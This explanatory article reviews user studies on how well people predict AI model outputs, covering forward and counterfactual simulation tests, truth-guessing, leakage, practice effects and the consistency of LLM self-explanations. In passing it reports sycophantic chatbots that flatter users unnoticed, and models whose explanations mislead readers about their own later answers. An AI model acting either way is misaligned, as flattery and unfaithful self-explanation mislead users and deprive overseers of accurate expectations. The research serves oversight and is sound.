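# Human Predictions of AI Model Behaviour: Accuracy, Confidence and Written Justifications in User Studies

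## What it means to predict a model's behaviour

An AI model's simulatability is how well a person can predict its outputs. Researchers measure it in user studies by asking people what a model will answer or do and comparing their guesses with what it produces. These studies grew out of research on interpretability, the attempt to make machine-learning systems understandable to people. Early studies used small models that priced apartments or classified film reviews, while recent ones mostly use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

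Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 volunteers trials of a typical form. The screen showed a yes/no question (the starter question), the answer a "robot" had given to it, and a related yes/no question (the follow-up question). The robot was GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Each volunteer rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were about the robot's answer to the follow-up question, guessed "yes" or "no", and wrote a short justification. In a second phase, the screen also showed the model's own explanation of its answer to the starter question.

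*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) includes a starter question about whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, seldom eat pork. The follow-up question is whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. Suppose a participant guesses "yes", marks a confidence of 4, and writes: "The robot thinks pork is rare in Morocco, and pork belly is pork." The guess is wrong because GPT-4 answered "no", whether or not pork belly is actually hard to find there. Hong and Roth likewise instruct volunteers to guess the robot's answer even if they think it mistaken or unreasonable.

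### Forward and counterfactual simulation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the two standard forms of the test. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, as first described, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must name a change to the input that would produce a different output.

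Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used modified versions of both forms with students and small classification models. Many explanations reveal the model's output, which makes forward simulation trivial, so they asked students to predict outputs for new inputs, separate from the explained examples. For the counterfactual form, the researchers edited the inputs and asked students what the model would output for the edited versions. They did this because predictions are easier to collect at scale than edits that people invent.

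Later work on language models has mostly kept their version, and "counterfactual simulation" now usually means predicting a model's output on a changed input after seeing its output on the unchanged one. This is easier than the original task of naming a change that flips the answer, which requires some idea of where the model's answer changes. A person given a ready-made yes/no question only has to guess the model's answer to it, and random guessing is right half the time.

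Studies also differ in how much may change between the two inputs. One of Hong and Roth's starter questions is whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered "no". The follow-up is the same question, but supposes that someone has altered the Oscars to match real pins in size, shape and weight, which makes it a counterfactual in the ordinary sense. Chen and colleagues count any related question as a counterfactual if the explanation has some bearing on it. For their second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth drew another question about the same Wikipedia passage. Accuracy figures from tests with the same name can therefore reflect quite different tasks.

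### Mental models

These tests probe the participant's mental model of the system, which is an understanding of how it behaves that lets them form expectations about cases they have not seen. Chen and colleagues write this as a function. A person sees an input *x*, the model's output and its explanation, and from these forms a function *h*. For any new input *x′*, *h(x′)* is the output the person expects, or a blank if they cannot tell. Prediction accuracy is the share of test inputs for which *h(x′)* equals the model's actual output. In the Casablanca example, *h* gives "yes" for pork belly and the model gives "no", so the prediction is wrong.

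A wrong prediction of this kind does not show whether the explanation misdescribed the model or the person filled a gap with information the model lacks. Chen and colleagues imagine a model whose explanation for an answer is that omnivores can use chopsticks. People who know that pigs are omnivores will expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. But if the model has not learned that pigs are omnivores, it could answer "no" without contradicting its explanation.

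Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) stress in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* that the mental models people build from feedback can be no more accurate than that feedback. They distinguish functional mental models, which cover what a system does on the surface, from structural ones, which match its inner workings. An ordinary chat window shows only text, so its users can form only functional models. A prediction test checks only the output, so a person can pass it with either kind. Hase and Bansal take successful prediction as a sign that a person understands why the model behaves as it does, but a raw score can't establish that. Someone who always guesses that the model will answer correctly will score well on any model that is usually right, so experimenters need to choose questions that prevent this.

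### Answers, correctness and conduct

In the pork-belly trial, participants predict which answer the model will give. In other studies, they predict whether the model will be correct or what traits it will show. Writers on the subject often treat all these predictions as one skill.

Predicting whether a model will be correct differs from predicting what it will answer, and a person may be able to do only one of them. Someone who cannot do calculus may rightly expect a model to solve an integral without knowing what the solution will be. The same person might know from experience which drug a model tends to recommend for a complaint, but not whether the recommendation is sound. Only someone who knows the true answer can derive one prediction from the other, and if they expect the model to be wrong, they can derive its answer only when the question has two options. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan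 (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied predictions of correctness. They collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from what a model gets right or wrong to where else it might succeed, and found the generalisations consistent enough for a program to predict.

Conduct is harder to define, because there is no set of correct answers to compare it with. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had 80 people write a system prompt (the standing instructions that set up a chatbot) for a companion offering emotional support. The participants then rated how far their prompt would bring out traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user). They misjudged eleven of the fifteen traits that the researchers could analyse. The study used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was a small model even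 at the time.

Some of the error in that result may come from how the traits were measured. Karny and colleagues calculated each trait score from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, rather than by counting empathetic or toxic replies. These scores tracked the intended trait level well for some traits and badly for others, with the share of variance explained ranging from 0.90 down to 0.34 for hallucination, or making things up. The study also compared participants' 0-to-10 ratings with rescaled scores, so a participant who ordered the traits correctly but rated them all too high would still be counted as wrong.

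A model's behaviour also changes during a conversation. In their 2026 experiment with 246 people and the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Karny and colleagues compared participants' ratings with the model's trait scores at the start of a chat, at its end, and averaged over all turns. A rating can be close to one of these scores and far from another, so a prediction means little unless it specifies which part of the conversation it refers to. People may also fail to notice a model's behaviour while using it. In the interviews in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), only 7 of 24 people who had used a more and a less sycophantic chatbot could describe a difference related to sycophancy, which would have left the other 17 with little basis for predicting it.

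### Predicting, judging and relying

A person predicts a model's output before seeing it. After seeing it, they can judge whether it is right and then decide how far to rely on it. An experiment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) separates these steps unusually well. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. They first guessed what price the model would give, then saw the model's price and rated their confidence that it was correct, and finally gave their own estimate.

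Three differences capture the results. Write *m* for the model's price, *g* for the participant's guess at it, *e* for the participant's own estimate and *a* for the actual selling price:

- |*m* − *g*| is the error in predicting the model;
- |*m* − *e*| is the distance the participant keeps from the model's advice, so a small value means heavy reliance;
- |*a* − *e*| is the error of the final estimate.

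All participants saw the same apartments and, for nearly all of those apartments, the same model prices; only the presentation of the model differed. Some participants saw a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area) and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could also see how much each feature added to the price. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model with these amounts shown predicted the model's prices most accurately.

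Seeing the model's workings helped much less when the model was wrong. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it heavily overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the workings gave estimates closer to the inflated price than participants who could not, whether the model used two features or eight. A second experiment with 750 people gave the same result. So people can see a model's rule, use it well to predict the model, and still miss a case where the rule fails. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted participants from the odd floor plan. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference nearly disappeared. The evidence compares groups and comes mainly from one extreme apartment. For a less extreme one, with one bedroom and two bathrooms,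 the groups' estimates were about equally far from the model's price.

People's confidence in a model also didn't always match how much they relied on it, though the evidence for this is weaker. In the first experiment, people expressed slightly more confidence in the open two-feature model than in the closed eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their own estimates followed both models equally closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

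Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether results from asking people to predict an AI's decisions also hold when people make decisions with its help. Their simulated AI judged whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a certain level, and explained its decision with either photographs of similar plates or a list of ingredients. When people had to predict the AI's decision, the type of explanation made no difference. With either type, they were right 64% of the time, and about 40% of the time when the explanation was faulty. A separate group made the decision themselves after seeing the AI's recommendation. When that recommendation was wrong, 63% of their decisions were right with the photographs and 48% with the ingredient lists. People preferred the photographs in the prediction task but the ingredient lists in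 the decision task. Buçinca and colleagues attribute these differences to attention, because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can skip it and accept the advice.

### Why the skill matters

People decide where to use a model partly by guessing where it will do well. If they guess badly, a better model can produce worse results because they use it for the wrong tasks. Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that, when the stakes were high, more capable models, including GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Those models have long been superseded, but the mechanism does not depend on any particular model. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that an accurate mental model of an AI system protects against misuse and overtrust, especially in fields such as medicine and law.

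Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Whoever is responsible for oversight and approves such a system must therefore use the cases they have seen to predict how it will behave in the rest. A simulation test measures how good those predictions are.

Researchers also use prediction to test explanations. They measure how accurately people predict with and without an explanation, and treat the difference as the explanation's value. Hong and Roth's second paper recommends this measure for comparing very different kinds of explanation, such as a highlighted sentence and a paragraph of reasoning. The measure differs from plausibility, which is how convincing and factually sound an explanation seems. GPT-4's remarks on pork in Morocco were plausible but still led to a wrong expectation. It also differs from faithfulness, which is how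 well an explanation matches the process that produced the answer. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of a model's internal weights would be perfectly faithful, but no human could use it to predict anything.

### The ceiling set by variable answers

The apartment model returned the same price each time, but language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs. Karny and colleagues cite this non-determinism as one reason the effects of a system prompt are hard to foresee. It also limits how accurate any human predictor can be.

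Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question in 80% of runs and "no" in the rest. A participant who knows this should always guess "yes", which will be right 80% of the time. No other strategy has a higher expected accuracy, so 80% is the ceiling for that question. Guessing "yes" four times in five, to mirror the model, succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The ceiling for any question is the probability of the model's most common answer, and the ceiling for a test is the average across its questions. If half the questions always get the same answer and the other half split 80 to 20, the ceiling is 90%, and a participant who scores 85% is five points below it. Luck is likely to carry a score well above the ceiling only on a short test.

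Recording the model's answer once and scoring every participant against it does not remove the limit on accuracy, because participants cannot know which answer that run produced. A researcher can instead run each question many times and score guesses against the most common answer. Perfect accuracy then becomes possible, but participants are now predicting what the model usually answers.

Repeated runs also allow an estimate of the ceiling on prediction accuracy, though a small number of runs will overestimate it. If a model is evenly split between "yes" and "no", the true ceiling is 50%, but the more common answer will make up about 62% of ten runs on average, by chance. Hong and Roth's user study scored volunteers against GPT-4's actual follow-up answers and reported no repeated runs, so its accuracy figures cannot be used to separate errors caused by misreading the model from those made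 unavoidable by its variability.

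## How a prediction test is built and scored

In a typical prediction test, researchers choose a set of inputs and record the model's output for each one. Participants study some examples of the model's behaviour and make a first round of predictions. The researchers then provide explanations, collect a second round of predictions, and subtract the first accuracy from the second. Hase and Bansal followed this order in their 2020 experiment, which they designed to rule out several ways of scoring well without understanding the model.

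The researchers tested 32 undergraduates in person, all of whom had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They dropped two students who failed a screening test and one who finished suspiciously fast. Ten students took a second test with new material, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

The students predicted the outputs of two small neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative and was right about 81% of the time. The other used a table of facts about people to classify them as earning more or less than $50,000 a year and was right about 83% of the time.

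### The steps of the test

Hase and Bansal chose test items so that the network was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. They needed only one recorded output per item, because this kind of classifier always gives the same output for the same input.

In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 inputs, each with its true label and the network's output. They then put these examples away and predicted the output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had. Next they reviewed the same 16 examples, this time with an explanation of each output, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The new inputs never came with explanations.

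The counterfactual simulation test relied less on memory. Each item showed an input, its true label, the network's output and an edited version of the input, and students predicted the output for the edited version. For film reviews, a program made the edits by swapping a few words for related ones. One review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and its edited version began "Mostly just bothers". The network classified both as positive. In the second round, students saw the same items with an explanation of the output for the original input. Among students who saw explanations from two of the more successful methods, three of six predictions for this review were right in the first round and five of six in the second.

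Each test used one of five explanation methods:

- LIME lists the features, such as words, that pushed the output one way or the other, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output will very probably stay the same.
- The prototype method shows the known example that the input most resembles.
- The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that ends in the opposite output.
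- The composite method combines the other four.

The prototype method needs its own network, which classifies inputs by their resemblance to stored examples. Students in that condition therefore predicted the behaviour of a slightly different model from the one used in the other conditions.

Hase and Bansal added four safeguards to this design. They kept the explained inputs separate from the tested ones, measured a baseline without explanations, balanced the items between those the model got right and those it got wrong, and made students predict every item. They described their tests as the first to include all four safeguards.

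### What the students gained

Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted 62.67% of outputs for film reviews and 70.74% for income. The table gives the change after explanations in percentage points, with the 95% confidence interval as a ± margin. The same predictions appear twice, grouped once by type of data and once by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
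|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

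Only two of the twenty intervals exclude zero. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by between 2 and 20 points, and prototypes raised it in the counterfactual tests by between 1 and 18. The other results are inconclusive. The composite method's result for film reviews, for example, is compatible with anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15. Even the two clear results warrant some caution, because twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce one statistically significant result on average if no explanation had any effect.

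Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. These ratings did not predict students' accuracy. In the counterfactual tests, when an explanation was rated 5 rather than 4, accuracy differed by between −2.9 and +5.2 points for film reviews and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for income. The composite explanations were among the best rated, at 5.10 on the income data, but accuracy on that data barely changed.

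*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) found a similar gap in a different task. Its 189 participants learned to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security benefits. Some received useful explanations and others received explanations that added no information. The two groups were equally satisfied, but those with useful explanations made smaller errors. Researchers who want to know whether explanations help people predict a model therefore have to test people's predictions, not just ask whether they found the explanations helpful.

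### Truth-guessing

Hase and Bansal balanced their items to prevent truth-guessing, in which a participant predicts that the model will give the answer the participant believes is correct.

Suppose a participant answers 90% of a set of yes/no questions correctly and always predicts that the model will give the same answer they did. The model is right on 95% of the questions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the participant's. The prediction is correct when both are right, which happens 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time. It is also correct when both are wrong, because their wrong answers must match. This adds 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%, for a total score of 86%.

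More generally, if the participant knows a share *q* of the answers and the model is right on a share *c* of the items, truth-guessing scores

*qc* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*).

If the model is right on exactly half the questions in a set, *c* is 0.5 and the score is 50% for any value of *q*. So an expert and a novice who both predict that the model will give whatever answer they think is correct will do no better than chance.

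Other simple strategies need their own checks. Hase and Bansal made positive and negative outputs equally common, so always guessing "positive" would also score 50%. In the counterfactual tests, they chose edits that left the output unchanged half the time, so repeating the model's original answer would give no advantage. They couldn't balance the edited inputs by whether the model was correct, because an invented review or person has no true label.

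Truth-guessing becomes a more serious problem as models improve. The participant in the example would score 74% on a model that is right 80% of the time and 89% on one that is right 99% of the time. Someone who truth-guesses and knows every answer mispredicts only the items the model gets wrong, which are one in five for the weaker model and one in a hundred for the stronger. A 100-question test of the stronger model might therefore contain only one item that distinguishes people who understand the model from people who just know the subject.

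Balancing also takes more work. A 100-item balanced set needs 50 wrong outputs, and finding them takes about 250 questions with a model that is right 80% of the time, 1,000 at 95%, and 5,000 at 99%. At 99% accuracy, mistakes in the answer key also start to matter. If the key is wrong on 1% of yes/no questions and the model is wrong on another 1%, about half of the model's apparent errors are really errors in the key. A set that looks balanced would then contain about 75% right outputs, and participants could again raise their scores by truth-guessing.

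A balanced set also doesn't resemble normal use. When a model is nearly always right, it makes sense to expect a right answer. Accuracy on a balanced set shows whether people can tell where the model will be wrong, but it underestimates how often they would predict the model correctly in everyday use.

Some researchers instead choose a task in which participants don't know the truth. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used two models that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, while the models were right 88% and 90% of the time. By the formula above, someone who predicted each model's answer by guessing the truth would be correct about 58% of the time for either model. Participants who saw no explanations predicted correctly 53% of the time for one model and 57% for the other, and explanations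 did not clearly improve these scores.

Even on a balanced set, a score above 50% doesn't prove that someone has learned about the model. The calculation assumes that the participant and the model make unrelated mistakes, but the same misleading text may fool both. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found this with LLM simulators, language models that make the predictions in place of people. On several balanced datasets, the simulators scored above 70% without explanations or examples of the model's behaviour. Always choosing the correct answer would score 50%, so a score of 70% requires matching at least 40% of the model's errors. People may also share some of a model's errors, which could explain part of the first-round accuracy of Hase and Bansal's students. Subtracting the first-round score removes this advantage if it is the same size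 in both rounds.

### Leakage

Hase and Bansal tested participants on different inputs from the ones they saw explained. This prevents leakage, in which an explanation gives away the output that participants have to predict. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) did not use this safeguard. Its participants classified 20 texts from each of two datasets, then predicted the model's output for the same texts while viewing its explanations. They could do well by reading the output off the explanation. They could also do well by guessing the correct label, because the models were right on 80% to 90% of these texts.

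Researchers sometimes want to evaluate the explanation of each output and can't use separate items. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a measure for this case. One question in the paper is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, with "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion" as the options. The model's answer was "exhaustion", and its explanation was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A reader can pick the model's answer from that explanation without thinking about the question.

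They say an explanation leaks if a predictor can work out the output from it without seeing the input. Using the language model T5 as the predictor, they estimated that even explanations written by people leak about 85% of the time for common-sense questions and about 97% of the time for a task of judging how two sentences are logically related. They don't treat this as a flaw in the explanations, since a good reason often points clearly to its conclusion. But it means high accuracy with an explanation is little evidence of what else the explanation contributes.

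The leakage-adjusted score takes three steps:

1. Sort the items into those with leaking explanations and those without.
2. In each group, subtract prediction accuracy with the input alone from accuracy with the input and explanation together.
3. Take the plain average of the two differences, so that each group counts equally regardless of its size.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. These raise accuracy on their items from 70% to 100%, while the other ten lower it from 70% to 60%. The overall gain is 26 points, but the adjusted score is the average of +30 and −10, which is 10 points.

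In the sentence task, T5 correctly predicted 99.97% of one model's outputs when given that model's explanations, and 93.72% of another's. The adjusted scores were much further apart, at +4.34 and −15.83, because the second model's explanations tended to mislead T5 when they didn't leak the output.

The adjustment reduces the influence of leakage but doesn't remove it, because the leaking group still supplies half the score. The other half can depend on very few items, such as the remaining 3% if 97% of explanations leak. To check T5's judgements, three of the researchers did its task for 600 data points. Their judgements of whether an explanation leaked correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but agreement on how much each explanation helped was weaker (0.29).

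Withholding explanations during the prediction round is simpler, and Arora and colleagues did this too. But explanations of earlier examples can still help simulators predict the model's output without showing how the model works. In some tests, Poché and colleagues replaced category names with labels such as "Class_1" so that simulators could not just classify the texts themselves. They also added a sham explanation that revealed which category each label stood for but contained no information about how the model worked. It beat every genuine explanation method. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a sham as a baseline whenever a test hides the category names.

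### Letting participants say "cannot tell"

Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every item because scores can otherwise favour explanations that apply to very few cases. An explanation that makes the answer clear for only one question in ten will score highly if participants skip the other nine and the researcher leaves those out of the score.

The same knowledge can produce very different scores, depending on whether the test allows "cannot tell" and how it counts that answer. Suppose a participant predicts a model's answers to 100 yes/no questions. The participant has a good idea of the answer on 50 of them, and is right on 45 of those, but has no idea about the rest. If the test forces a choice, the participant will guess the other 50 and get about 25 right, for a total of about 70%. If the test allows "cannot tell" and counts only the attempted questions, the score is 90%. If it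 counts every "cannot tell" as a wrong prediction, the score is 45%.

In their 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Chen and colleagues let annotators abstain when the model's explanation did not imply an answer to a follow-up question. The researchers dropped those questions, which left between 53% and 59% of the follow-up questions about general facts, depending on which language models had written them. The main score, precision, was the share of remaining questions on which the annotators' expectation matched the model's answer. A narrow explanation could still have high precision, so the researchers also measured how varied the remaining questions were.

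Letting annotators abstain separates what an explanation implies from what they fill in by guessing. But they must then judge whether the explanation settles how the model would answer, and they disagree about this. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, and the follow-up question was whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some annotators thought the explanation was enough because it showed the model comparing lifespans. Others thought it wasn't, because it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

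Forced choices avoid this disagreement but add lucky guesses, which make small differences harder to detect. If a test allows abstention, readers need both the share of items attempted and the accuracy on those items. Hong and Roth report both for their LLM judges, along with overall accuracy.

### What a before-and-after gain measures

Accuracy in the second round of Hase and Bansal's forward test could change for reasons other than the added explanations. By then, students had also read the 16 examples twice, attempted every test item once and become used to the task. Any of these could raise accuracy, while tiredness or boredom could lower it. Hase and Bansal's claim that any improvement is "attributable only to the addition of explanations" is therefore too strong. They did consider whether students with unusually low first scores were moving back towards the average, and found little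 sign that this produced their main results. However, their study had no group that repeated the task without explanations.

Practice can greatly improve people's predictions. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, studied a model that answers questions about images. People with no experience of the model predicted its exact answer 21% of the time. Another group first practised on 50 images, seeing the model's real answer after each prediction, and reached 51%. Adding explanations to the practice made no significant difference. If the researchers had compared only the untrained group with the group that received both feedback and explanations, they might have credited the explanations with most of the gain.

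Hase and Bansal's students received no feedback on their predictions, so they had less opportunity to learn from practice. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) argue in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that the fixed order still creates learning effects that can heavily bias the results. In their experiments, accuracy without explanations rose over three sessions from 55.7% to 62.9% when participants predicted the outputs of an image classifier for huskies and wolves, and from 70.1% to 78.6% with a classifier for leaves. Accuracy on a third set of images began and ended at 58.8%. These gains probably overstate the effect of a second look, because each session included five new examples.

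Hase and Bansal's results give a rough idea of how large the practice effect might be. Students repeated the task under all five explanation methods, so a practice effect should appear in every row of the table. In the forward tests, the five changes average only 0.2 points, which suggests that rereading the examples helped little, unless some explanations did enough harm to cancel the benefit. In the counterfactual tests, all five changes are positive and average 6 points, so either every method helped a little or students did better on their second attempt for other reasons. The prototype method's gain of 9.53 points is about 4 points above the average of the other four methods, and that difference may be closer to what prototypes contributed. Comparisons between the methods are safer than the absolute gains, since practice should affect all of them about equally.

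Adding a group that repeats both rounds without explanations would make it possible to estimate the effect of the explanations, by subtracting that group's gain from the explained group's gain. The difference would be less certain than the explained group's gain alone, because both gains carry error. If the repeating group's gain had been measured as precisely as the LIME group's was on the income data, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12.5 points, compared with 8.8 for the LIME group's gain alone. LIME's gain of 11.25 points would then no longer be clearly above zero, even if the repeating group had not improved at all, so a firm answer would have needed more students.

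Many researchers avoid the problem by giving each participant only one condition. Colin and colleagues did this and detected a large effect. In the last session of their husky and wolf experiment, people who had studied images in which a method called Grad-CAM highlighted the influential regions scored 84.1%, against 62.9% for those who had studied the same images without explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also uses separate groups. Each group saw heatmaps over charts, with the highlighted region overlapping the part that determined the AI's output by a different amount (100%, 85%, 70% or 55%).

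People who see explanations might do better than people who see none simply because the extra material makes them pay more attention. To test this, Colin and colleagues gave another group highlights that had nothing to do with the classifier. In the husky and wolf experiment, this group did slightly worse than the group with no explanations, so extra attention is unlikely to account for Grad-CAM's advantage.

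The control is easier to arrange when a program makes the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one simulator with explanations and another without them on the same examples, then compares their accuracy. A person can't start afresh after the first round. Hong and Roth's 2026 study with GPT-4 tested people before and after, without a control group that simply repeated the predictions. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain so small that a second look could explain it.

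## Predicting answers with the help of the model's explanations

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, either by writing out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting) or by giving a reason afterwards (post-hoc explanation). Both kinds of explanation should help people predict the model's answers to related questions if it applies the same reasoning to them.

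In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that people's inferences from GPT-4's explanations matched its later answers more than 80% of the time. In 2026, Hong and Roth found a match rate of 63%, also using GPT-4 and starter questions from the same collection. Much of the difference arises because the two teams gave people different tasks.

### What an explanation implies

Chen and colleagues begin with a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it will also answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though "no" is correct.

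They score explanations on precision and generality. Let *C* be the set of follow-up questions to which the explanation implies an answer. With *h(x′)* again standing for the reader's expectation, and *o(x′)* for the model's actual output,

precision = (number of questions in *C* with *h(x′)* = *o(x′)*) / (number of questions in *C*).

Generality measures how varied those questions are. If *α(x′, x″)* is the similarity of two questions on a scale from 0 to 1, then

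generality = 1 − (average of *α(x′, x″)* over all pairs of different questions in *C*).

One of their similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words in both, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can sparrows fly?" share one of three distinct words, so their similarity is 1/3. If an explanation settled only questions of this form, each about a different bird, its generality would be 0.67. The follow-up questions in the main experiment averaged 0.66 on this measure, so a score that high doesn't guarantee that the questions varied much.

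The starter questions came from StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Language models wrote ten follow-up questions for each explanation, which were meant to be answerable from the explanation. For each follow-up question, three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. To qualify, workers had to answer at least nine of eleven exam questions correctly.

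Precision for GPT-3.5 was 77.3% with chain-of-thought and 76.8% with post-hoc explanations. For GPT-4 it was 81.1% and 83.9%. Chen and colleagues had expected chain-of-thought to do better, because the model produces its answer after the reasoning, but they found no clear difference.

They also checked that the test could detect bad explanations. For questions that the model had answered correctly, they made it justify the answer it had rejected. Precision was 38.2% with these forced explanations and 83.4% with normal ones. The forced explanations led crowdworkers to expect the wrong answer more often than the right one, so explanations clearly shaped what they expected. But nobody in the study made predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the normal ones helped.

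Because crowdworkers could abstain, precision also differs from the accuracy they would have if they had to answer every question. In the main experiment, 59% of follow-up questions remained. If people answered 80% of those correctly and guessed the rest at random, their overall accuracy would be about 68%.

The instructions could also lower the score. Asked whether penguins can fly, a crowdworker judging what "all birds can fly" implies has to answer "yes", while someone free to guess would probably expect GPT-4 to know that they can't and would predict "no". Precision therefore measures how consistently a model follows its explanations, as people understand them. The accuracy of people's own best predictions could be higher or lower.

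In a second task, the models chose which of two replies to an online post people would prefer, and GPT-4 replaced the crowdworkers. Precision rose to between 85% and 93%, although only 66.7% of the models' choices were correct, compared with 75.9% on StrategyQA. So a model's answers can be more consistent with its explanations on a task where it makes more mistakes.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. They compared four explanations of each question, one of each kind from each model, and found almost no relationship between plausibility and precision (the average correlation was 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the method). Raters agreed only moderately about plausibility (0.39), and each explanation's precision was based on about six questions, so measurement noise may have hidden a weak relationship but is unlikely to have hidden a strong one. Training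 a model to give explanations that people like may therefore do little to make its behaviour easier to predict.

### Summaries and medical advice

People can't predict a whole summary word for word, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into small units of information and checked how many appeared in the model's next output. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, summarised news articles and answered medical questions from a Taiwanese health website.

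Suppose the model explains that a summary should include the key event and any quotations, which count as two units. Another article is a fair test only if it contains both. Precision is the share of units that appear in the model's summary of that article, so a summary with the event but no quotations scores 0.5. For medical advice, the new question had to include the patient's details, and precision was the share of the explanation's recommendations that appeared in the new advice.

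Two groups of three students checked the outputs, one group for news and the other for medical advice. With chain-of-thought explanations, precision was 0.81 on news and 0.51 on medical advice. With post-hoc explanations, it was 0.89 and 0.59. In a larger test, GPT-4 Turbo checked the outputs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 on news and from 0.46 to 0.66 on medical advice.

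Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that medical advice is harder to predict because one extra detail can change it. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly. If the person adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model may instead tell them to stop taking it.

The news scores probably overstate how much the explanations help. The researchers told the model to keep explanations abstract and not reveal the article's topic, which encourages units that fit most articles. For example, almost any summary of a news article mentions the key event, and readers would expect that without an explanation. Scoring each summary against the explanation for a different article would have shown how many matches occur anyway. The students also looked for each unit in a finished text, which is easier than predicting what the text will contain.

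The medical scores have a different weakness, which is that GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations into units without an error, compared with 96% of the news explanations. Limpijankit and colleagues attribute the low precision to the model's failure to follow its explanations, because precision rose to 1.00 when the model could see the original explanation while writing its new output. That shows the scoring works when the model follows an explanation, but badly extracted units could still have affected which follow-up questions counted as fair tests.

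### Guessing every answer

Hong and Roth required a prediction for every question. Their 28 volunteers were university students with advanced English. Most used language models frequently, but only two had detailed knowledge of explainable AI. GPT-4 had answered 50 starter questions from StrategyQA and given both chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations.

Each starter question had seven follow-up questions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 wrote one each. The other four changed the starter question in a specific way:

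- A flipped presupposition changes a condition that the question takes for granted, as in the question about Oscars remade to the size and weight of bowling pins.
- Added context puts one or two relevant facts into the question.
- A word substitution replaces the key term with a synonym or a broader term.
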